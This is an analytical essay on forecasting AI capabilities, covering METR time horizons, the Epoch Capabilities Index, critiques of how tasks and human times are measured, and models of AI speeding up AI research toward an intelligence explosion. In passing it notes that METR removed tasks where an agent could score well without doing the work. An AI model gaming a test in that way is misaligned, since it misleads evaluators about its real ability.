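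Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in explosive energy per kilogram. The researchers found no clear sign that they made explosions cheaper, although the evidence on costs is weak. The bomb still changed international politics, because a weapon light enough for one plane to carry could destroy a city. How much a jump matters depends on whether the feature that improved was the one limiting what people could do.

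Large effects can also come without a jump. Penicillin cures syphilis, but it produced no sudden drop in American deaths from the disease equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The price of books fell steeply after the printing press, but the earlier price trend is too unclear to show whether that was a jump. The more lasting change was that the number of books produced in western Europe, which had been doubling every 104 years, began to double every 43.

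An intelligence explosion might resemble this kind of change more than an isolated leap like the Eiffel Tower, since it would be an increase in the rate of progress. The study found several other changes of pace. After the superconductor discoveries of the 1980s, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, about fourteen times as fast as before. Aircraft speed records rose by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, and then by 129 miles per hour a year. But a faster pace may not last. *Halfway to the Singularity* observes that the speed of the fastest ordinary means of travel has hardly changed in the seventy years since jet airliners arrived.

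## AI capability trends and their extrapolation

Cheaper computing helps developers build better AI, but it is an indirect guide to what AI can do. To extrapolate ability itself, forecasters need a scale that gives meaningful scores to systems from both 2019 and 2026. A single test rarely provides one, because old systems score close to zero on hard tests and new systems score close to 100 percent on easy ones. Each test is therefore informative for only a few years. Two newer measures cover longer periods. One is based on how long tasks take people, and the other combines many tests into one scale.

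### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It measures length by how long the tasks take skilled humans, and calls the result the model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method.

The researchers began by timing people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and rewriting a financial program to run thirty times faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted the tasks and earned bonuses for finishing quickly. The length of a task is the geometric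 mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no suitable times and made their own estimates.

AI agents, which are models with tools for running code, then attempted each task about eight times. The researchers counted each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, they used human performance as the threshold for success.

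The next step was a logistic regression for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β × (log h − log t).

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are the values that best fit the curve to the model's results. When t equals h, x is 0 and the chance of success is one half, so h is the time horizon. The number β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

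For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent chance of success on tasks of about 15 minutes. With natural logarithms, these figures put β very close to 1, and the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). The predicted chance of success is then 59/(59 + 120), or 33 percent, on a two-hour task and 11 percent on an eight-hour task.

These percentages are averages over tasks that vary widely in difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third.

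Kwa and colleagues at METR plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. An exponential curve fitted these data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. They did not use a logistic curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, so they could not get a usable estimate of a ceiling from the data.

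### What an hour on this scale means

A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long an AI system can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times are for people who are new to the project. When contractors and regular maintainers fixed the same problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. An hour of a contractor's work may therefore be only 3 to 12 minutes of work for someone who knows the code.

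The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored them on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear criteria for success or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Performance improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others, which suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without changing its doubling time, although none of the tasks were as messy as research.

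The doubling time is more reliable than any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon but has less effect on how fast horizons grow. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

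### The trend in November 2026

By May 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old pace. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. At the new rate, a horizon of 27 hours would reach 167 hours around September 2027.

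On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. They do worse when the work needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. Models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and when models designed new evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The same article says METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the staff finding no design useful, but either verdict is far short of the results in coding.

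Figures from real work inside AI companies show a similar gap. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), an article on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. With β at 1, METR's formula gives a model with a 27-hour horizon a 90 percent chance of completing a three-hour task. OpenAI's agents may have had a shorter horizon, and the company did not time tasks as METR does, but these differences would have to be large to account for the whole gap.

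In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the horizons at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. The horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. He attributes the gap partly to selection, because benchmark designers prefer tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong. His benchmark figures are converted from another index, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

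A 33-fold gap matters less for an extrapolation than it seems to, because it is only about five doublings. If horizons in real work were also doubling every 3.6 months, they would be about 18 months behind the benchmark. A slower growth rate would matter much more, because the delay would keep getting longer. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. That could be the start of a lasting divergence, but four months is little more than one doubling time, which is a short period to judge from.

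### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the other approach and combines existing benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

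The slope α is large if a benchmark's questions are about equally hard and small if their difficulty varies a lot. A model whose ability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D scores 50 percent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. The paper used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Researchers can compare AI models that took different benchmarks if other models took both. Those other models' scores show how much harder one benchmark is than the other. Chess websites similarly rate players and puzzles on a single scale. The scale for models and benchmarks has no natural zero, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0.

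GPT-4 (March 2023) has an ability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 (2025) has an ability of 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula predicts a score of 23 percent for GPT-4 and 88 percent for GPT-5.

The ability of the best models had risen by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues extended this line to about 4.4 units in October 2028. To make that number easier to interpret, they compared their scores with METR's measurements and obtained

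time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

For GPT-5, this gives a time horizon of about three hours, somewhat longer than METR's figure. If C rises steadily, the horizon grows exponentially, and a rise of 0.55 units a year implies that it doubles roughly every four months.

The forecast time horizon for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These are apparently weeks of 168 hours, because the formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4, and 17 working weeks would be only 680 hours. Seventeen 168-hour weeks is about 2,900 hours, but rounding could explain the difference, since an error of 0.1 in the score changes the horizon by 45 percent. A forecast that looks precise on the index can therefore be very imprecise in hours.

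One number cannot capture every ability. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The index is also skewed toward mathematics and reasoning, which many of its benchmarks test.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of progress had changed. The best fit had a break in April 2024, when progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is weak evidence on its own, because the same method produced false positives 38 percent of the time in simulated data with no acceleration, and the estimated speedup of 1.95 times fell just short of the factor of two they required.

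A newer analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), supports the finding. It compared how well eight curves predicted later data on four measures. Three measures had accelerated: the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. The best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

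One of the eight curves was a hyperbola, which rises without limit as it approaches a critical date. It was not the best curve overall, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

### From 27 hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times the 27 hours that METR measured in November 2026. Going from 27 hours to a working year takes about 6.2 doublings, since 2^6.2 is about 74. The forecast date depends on the doubling time the forecaster assumes.

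- If each doubling takes seven months, as it did on average between 2019 and early 2025, the total is 6.2 × 7, or about 43 months, which leads to mid-2030.
- If each takes 3.6 months, the total is about 22 months, which leads to the fall of 2028.
- If the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the total is about 17 months, which leads to the spring of 2028.

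In the third case, the time needed for n doublings is

3.6 + 3.6 × 0.9 + 3.6 × 0.9² + … = 36 × (1 − 0.9^n).

With n = 6.2, the total is about 17 months. As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks toward zero and the total approaches 36 months but never exceeds it. Infinitely many doublings fit into three years, so the curve reaches infinity in November 2029.

That date follows from the assumption that each doubling time is 10 percent shorter than the last, not from any measurement of AI. The time to infinity is 3.6 months divided by the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. The table keeps the same starting point and varies only that fraction.

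| Each doubling takes | Months to 2,000 hours | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 29 | never |
| the same time | 22 | never |
| 1% less | 22 | 360 |
| 5% less | 20 | 72 |
| 10% less | 17 | 36 |
| 20% less | 13 | 18 |

If each doubling takes 1 percent less time than the last, the forecast for a working year hardly changes, but the extrapolation gains a critical date thirty years away. Even a 10 percent shrinkage would be hard to detect at first, because the second doubling would take 3.24 months instead of 3.6, a difference of 11 days, and the 2025 paper's confidence interval for the doubling time was 19 percent either way after six years of data.

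The doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6, but this looks more like a single change of pace around 2024, as in Epoch AI's two straight lines, than like a doubling time that keeps getting shorter. A single change of pace produces no critical date. Spread over the five or so doublings between early 2025 and November 2026, the fall would be about 12 percent per doubling, but the seven-month figure was an average over six years. When Kwa and colleagues looked only at models from 2024, they got a doubling time of 104 days, or 3.4 months, which is close to the current 3.6, though they had too few models to trust that figure.

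A model could in principle have an infinite time horizon, whereas population and output cannot be infinite. It would only have to succeed on at least half the tasks of every length that people can complete. Such a model would be extremely useful, but it would not need to be more intelligent than the people who do those tasks, and an infinite time horizon would not imply that it could improve itself without limit.

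### Reasons to expect a change of pace

The main argument for acceleration is that AI systems increasingly do AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI's own contribution. If better models produce better models sooner, the doubling time should keep falling. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

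Time horizons could also accelerate for a reason unrelated to AI research. Suppose an agent has a 4 percent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, which gives it an even chance of finishing a task of about 17 hours. If developers reduce that hourly risk by one percentage point a year, the horizon grows hyperbolically, rising to 23 hours, then 34, then 69, and becoming infinite in the fourth year, when the risk reaches zero. Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that repeating a failed action accounted for 12 of the 31 failures they examined from a version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 from OpenAI's later model o1. But the last errors may well be the hardest to remove. If the risk instead falls by a fixed percentage each year, the horizon grows only exponentially.

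The case for a slowdown rests on the cause of the 2024 speedup, which Epoch AI links partly to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct answers. Developers could expand this training quickly while it used a small part of their computing power. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only as fast as total computing power, and Ho and colleagues warn that this growth may slow too. Reinforcement learning also works best when a computer can check the answer, so it may have raised scores on coding and mathematics much faster than ability in work where success is a matter of judgment, such as choosing which research to pursue.

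AI research has other bottlenecks. OpenAI said in its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not increase as much. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling of speed at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI labor from helping much. He still considers it plausible that such a shortage will limit progress later.

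Detecting a change in the growth rate will take more human work as METR's time horizon gets longer. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 270 hours in November 2027. If the doubling times instead shrink by 10 percent, it will be about 390 hours. To distinguish these two trends, METR would need tasks that take skilled people seven to ten working weeks. Ten human attempts at one 270-hour task would take 2,700 hours, more than all the human attempts in METR's 2025 paper combined.

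## How the choice of tasks, models and dates changes AI trends

METR had already changed its tasks once before the harder tasks of November 2026. It kept the same method, so comparing results from before and after the change can show how much the trend depends on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, describes how METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR generally removed or revised a task because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could score well without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 of its 33 models.

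| Models since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The match in the first row means little because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks. It kept their old estimates and joined them to the new ones.

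The new tasks make progress since 2023 look faster because they lowered the horizon estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, rose from 289 minutes to 320. Between these two models, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old tasks, doubling every 5.6 months, and 91-fold on the new tasks, doubling every 4.9 months.

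METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which is hard to avoid without a strict rule for choosing tasks. The confidence intervals for the two doubling times since 2023 overlap (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days), but they show how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and these two suites share 155 tasks.

### When the trend begins

The start date matters even more than the tasks. With the new suite, moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 cuts the estimated doubling time from 196 days to 89. If progress really sped up around 2024, as Epoch AI's analysis suggests, the average since 2019 is out of date. But someone who picks the start date after looking at a chart can nearly always find a steep stretch, and a short stretch contains few models.

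*METR Time Horizons* presented the January update to forecasters as confirmation that growth had sped up from about 3.3-fold to about tenfold a year. Only the 2025 models were new evidence for this, because the 2024 models had suggested the speedup in the first place.

Extending the three trends from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes gives forecasts for November 2026 of 19 hours at the pace since 2019, 37 hours at the pace since 2023 and 92 hours at the pace since 2024. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours that month. Growth from 320 minutes to 27 hours would imply one doubling every five months, although their own estimate is 3.6 months. This isn't a fair test of any of these rates, because the two figures come from different tasks and the difference between them combines the change in AI with the change in tasks.

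Forecasts also depend on the choice of curve. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the January data. They fit about equally well but give very different forecasts. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's 2025 paper, gives an example in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note from METR (2026). In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one parameter sets how quickly the doubling time shrinks. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating it.

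The measured growth rate of time horizons also depends on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces METR's 50 percent threshold with a comparison to human reliability, defining the horizon as the longest task on which an AI model is more reliable than the people METR timed. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's measure over the same period. The new horizon is the task length at which the success curves for people and AI cross. That length can grow toward infinity as the curves become parallel, so this measure can produce a critical date even if AI improves steadily.

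### How well anyone knows the human times

METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a contributor of one task doubts its time estimates because METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard version.

Alexander Barry measured the size of such errors in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, another note from METR (2026). About 80 percent of individual human attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of the estimates fell within a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks at the top of the list are probably shorter than their listed lengths. If ten tasks all take about eight hours and one is listed at 20 hours, it tops the list because someone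 overestimated it.

Overestimates of this kind raise the horizons of the best models, because only they succeed on the longest tasks. Barry's rough correction lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent and barely affected models before Opus 4.5. It would therefore slow the recent trend slightly, but he could not rule out that no correction was needed.

ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis changed doubling times by less than 10 percent, also counted people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. Counting them raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. According to Kwa, METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. The increase is about as large as Barry's correction, which lowers horizons, so the true level of the horizon remains quite uncertain.

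An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. At one doubling every 3.6 months, even the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered would move the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

An error in task lengths that grows with the length of the task biases the measured doubling time. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, so that a task listed as ten times longer than another is really twelve times longer. Then every tenfold rise in the measured horizon is a twelvefold rise in the true one, and the true doubling time is 7 percent shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler had no data to test for this bias and asked METR for it.

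Kwa thinks errors of this kind in the human times hardly affect the trend since 2019, because the tasks range over a factor of about 10,000 in length. However, he relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that systematic errors in the times for the longest tasks could distort the estimated acceleration in 2025.

### Equal ratios, unequal gains

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether they represent equal progress, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They modeled the chance of success as

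log odds of success = α − β × f(log t),

where t is the human time, α is the system's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and let the data determine its shape.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were therefore about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, and a system needed only a small gain in ability to move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. Moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours required a much larger gain.

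They checked the spline by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. It beat a straight-line version on all twelve of their measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the two methods nearly agree, so the recent horizons barely change. The exponential growth also holds, because release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge it.

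They also plotted α, the estimated ability, over time. After they rescaled α, it matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the horizons they had estimated themselves did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability with somewhat misleading labels in minutes and hours.

This matters for extrapolation because nobody knows the shape of f for tasks longer than about 30 hours. If 100-hour and 1,000-hour tasks turn out to be about equally hard for AI, a small gain in ability will multiply the horizon by ten, and the chart will appear to show an explosion. If difficulty instead rises steeply with task length, steady progress will look like a slowdown.

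### Record-setters near the ceiling

A test becomes less precise when models pass most of it. In a simplified suite of 31 eight-hour tasks, a model should complete a share of h/(h + t), where h is its horizon and t is the task length, both in hours. A 30-hour horizon gives 79 percent, or between 24 and 25 tasks, and a 60-hour horizon gives 88 percent, or about 27, so doubling the horizon adds only about three tasks.

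In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, revisits her January 2026 prediction that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks of that prediction, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. By March she considered her forecasts for software much too low, although the 95 percent confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November estimate of 27 hours was close to her original forecast, but METR measured it on harder tasks than she had in mind.

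Barry found that a few tasks, or a slightly different curve, could greatly change the result for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published lowered the model's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because it had done very well on five published research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Barry also changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve slope gently, so it fell to 50 percent at a longer task length. Still, most reasonable changes to the method left the horizon inside its very wide confidence interval.

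METR also fits its trend to record-setting models, which favors models whose horizons were overestimated by chance. Suppose five models all have a true horizon of 10 hours, and independent errors put each measurement within a factor of two of the truth 95 percent of the time. The highest measurement will average about 15 hours. If the errors widen to a factor of 3.5, as they did for Opus 4.6, it will average about 21 hours. Overestimating every record by the same factor would not change the trend's slope, but a bias that grows as models approach the ceiling makes progress look faster. Real models attempt the same tasks and share many of the errors, so the effect should be smaller than in this example.

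The chart also omits some strong models. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those it had not reported on, and warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record.

shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, goes further and argues that the exponential trend is almost a tautology. METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered in 2025. Under a logistic formula, one more success raises a model's horizon by some factor, and METR adds a model when it expects a new record. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* replied that the trend also rests on six years of earlier models and on similar results from other tests.

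The reply is right about the trend. Even if each extra success multiplies the horizon, the horizon grows exponentially only if models gain successes at a steady rate, which no formula guarantees. The criticism is stronger for individual models, since a developer who trains a model on tasks like those 14 could raise its horizon a lot without making it better at most other work.

### Time horizons outside software

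METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine benchmarks. Models' horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. At that rate a tenfold gain takes five and a half years, compared with one year at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

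METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR graph* for Transformer, gives little weight to this agreement across domains. He argued there that the benchmarks share the same flaws: the human completion times are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic and AI companies train for them. METR made a related point, that people may create benchmarks mostly in areas where they expect progress soon. Self-driving, the only series not taken from a benchmark, was also the slowest. This gives Witkin some support, but driving differs from office work in too many ways for one case to settle the matter.

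The time a task takes people doesn't always predict how hard it is for AI. METR found that models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones, so it reported no time horizon for video. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's model o1 could do it.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found only a weak link between how long a task takes a person and whether AI models succeed at it, across a wide range of jobs. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations and had workers with experience of each job rate the answers of 41 models. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The models succeeded 60 percent of the time, and their success rate was only about 7 percentage points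 lower on tasks ten times longer. On METR's tasks, the formula h/(h + t) implies that a model with a 50 percent chance of success on one task has a 9 percent chance on a task ten times longer.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is faster than most estimates for software. The same data show success rates rising by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, which sounds much less dramatic. The slope of their curve reconciles the two figures. A tenfold increase in length lowers the log odds of success by 0.27, so a doubling lowers them by

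0.27 × log₁₀ 2 = 0.08.

In office work, near a success rate of 60 percent, each gain of about 2 percentage points counts as a doubling of the horizon, so a gain of 8 to 10 points a year makes four or five doublings. On METR's software tasks, a doubling raises the chance of success on a task from 50 percent to 67 percent. A forecaster who compares only doubling times would conclude that AI is improving at least as fast in office work as in software, even though each doubling in office work is a much smaller gain.

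Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88 to 97 percent by 2030 if the trend continues, which they regard as an upper bound. Their sample also favors AI somewhat, because they used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which a language model would cut the time needed by at least a tenth.

### Saturated mathematics and unfinished freelance work

Two hard benchmarks from 2025 give different impressions of the same period. The best model scored about 5 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent on a revised version by September 2026. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to measure further progress.

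*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges counted an agent's work as a success if it was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

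Someone who judged AI by FrontierMath in late 2026 could conclude that it had no hard problems left to solve. In late 2025, the Remote Labor Index could have suggested that AI could do hardly any paid work, but the score rose more than sixteenfold over the next thirteen months. Mazeika and colleagues had seen signs of steady improvement even when scores were at the bottom of the scale, because they also had judges compare the agents' work with one another's.

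Odds allow a fairer comparison of the two benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the odds of success went from 19 to 1 against to about 41 to 1 in favor, a 770-fold increase. On the freelance projects they increased about 27-fold, roughly half as much on a logarithmic scale. A model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 70 percent of METR-style tasks that take 11.5 hours, well above the best freelance score. Even the freelance projects were easier to test than much real work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve physical labor, dealing with other people or waiting to see results.

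Part of the difference probably comes from reinforcement learning, since a computer can check answers in mathematics but the freelance projects need human judges. Kwa points out that this affects METR's tasks too. Companies can train on any task a computer can grade, so a benchmark would have to be more realistic than their training tasks to avoid overstating real ability. METR's staff also mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, which favors areas where progress is about to happen.

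METR has measured some of the gap between passing a test and doing the job. In a March 2026 study described in its *Notes*, the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the programming solutions that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

Kwa still stands by the long-run trend. He considers the slope and the extrapolation to a one-month horizon more important than any single model's score, and he says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He also warns against treating a longer horizon as a measure of how much work AI takes over. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix. He writes that to learn how much AI speeds up research, METR would need records of the time people spend giving instructions, waiting, checking the results and doing the rest of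 the work themselves.

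## Models of AI speeding up AI research

Extending a trend makes sense as long as its causes stay the same. Some forecasters expect AI progress to depart from its past trends because AI systems are beginning to do AI research, which they hardly did while those trends were forming. These forecasters therefore model the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Whether this loop leads to an explosion depends on how much improvement each round of research brings.

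### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) argues that a machine smarter than people could design better machines than people can, which is hard to dispute. It adds that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. This doesn't follow, because each new machine might be only slightly better than the last, or take much longer to design.

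The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His argument has three premises:

- Equivalence: people will build AI as intelligent as humans.
- Extension: if they do, AI more intelligent than any human will follow.
- Amplification: if that happens, AI will follow that is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

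Chalmers's argument does not predict a date, because he allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and he sets aside wars, bans and anything else that might stop the work.

The amplification premise carries most of the weight. Someone can accept that AI will overtake people and still doubt that it will go on to leave them far behind. Chalmers supports the premise with what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He acknowledges that this could fail. A 10 percent gain in one generation might lead to only a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Multiplying these gains together gives

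1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21.

In that case an endless series of ever smarter machines would never get more than about 21 percent beyond its starting point.

Chalmers also describes a case in which the feedback does produce runaway growth. Each machine takes two years of its own working time to build a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and twice as fast. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. He notes that the laws of physics would end the process before then. The four-year limit exists only because speed doubles. If the machines gained intelligence but not speed, every generation would take two years, and intelligence would grow by about 5 percent a year.

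### A simple model of the feedback

The same question can be put as a single number. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI ability developers get from a given amount of computing. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into software so far, and suppose that

S = E^r, in suitable units.

The exponent r measures the returns to research. To double S, researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r), which is 1.78 if r is 1.2 and 2.38 if r is 0.8.

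While people do the research, the pace depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, the pace depends on how good the AI is, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S. Compare one doubling of S with the next. The second needs 2^(1/r) times as much additional effort, but AI is doing the research twice as fast. The time it takes is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2 this is 0.89, so each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last. At r = 0.8 it is 1.19, so each takes 19 percent more. In the table, the first doubling after automation takes six months.

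| r | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years | never |
| 1 | the same time | 5 years | never |
| 1.2 | 11% less | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 1.5 | 21% less | 2.2 years | 2.4 years |

This is another form of the growth equation that Sandberg discusses, with φ = 2 − 1/r. An r above 1 gives a critical date, but software can't become infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall.

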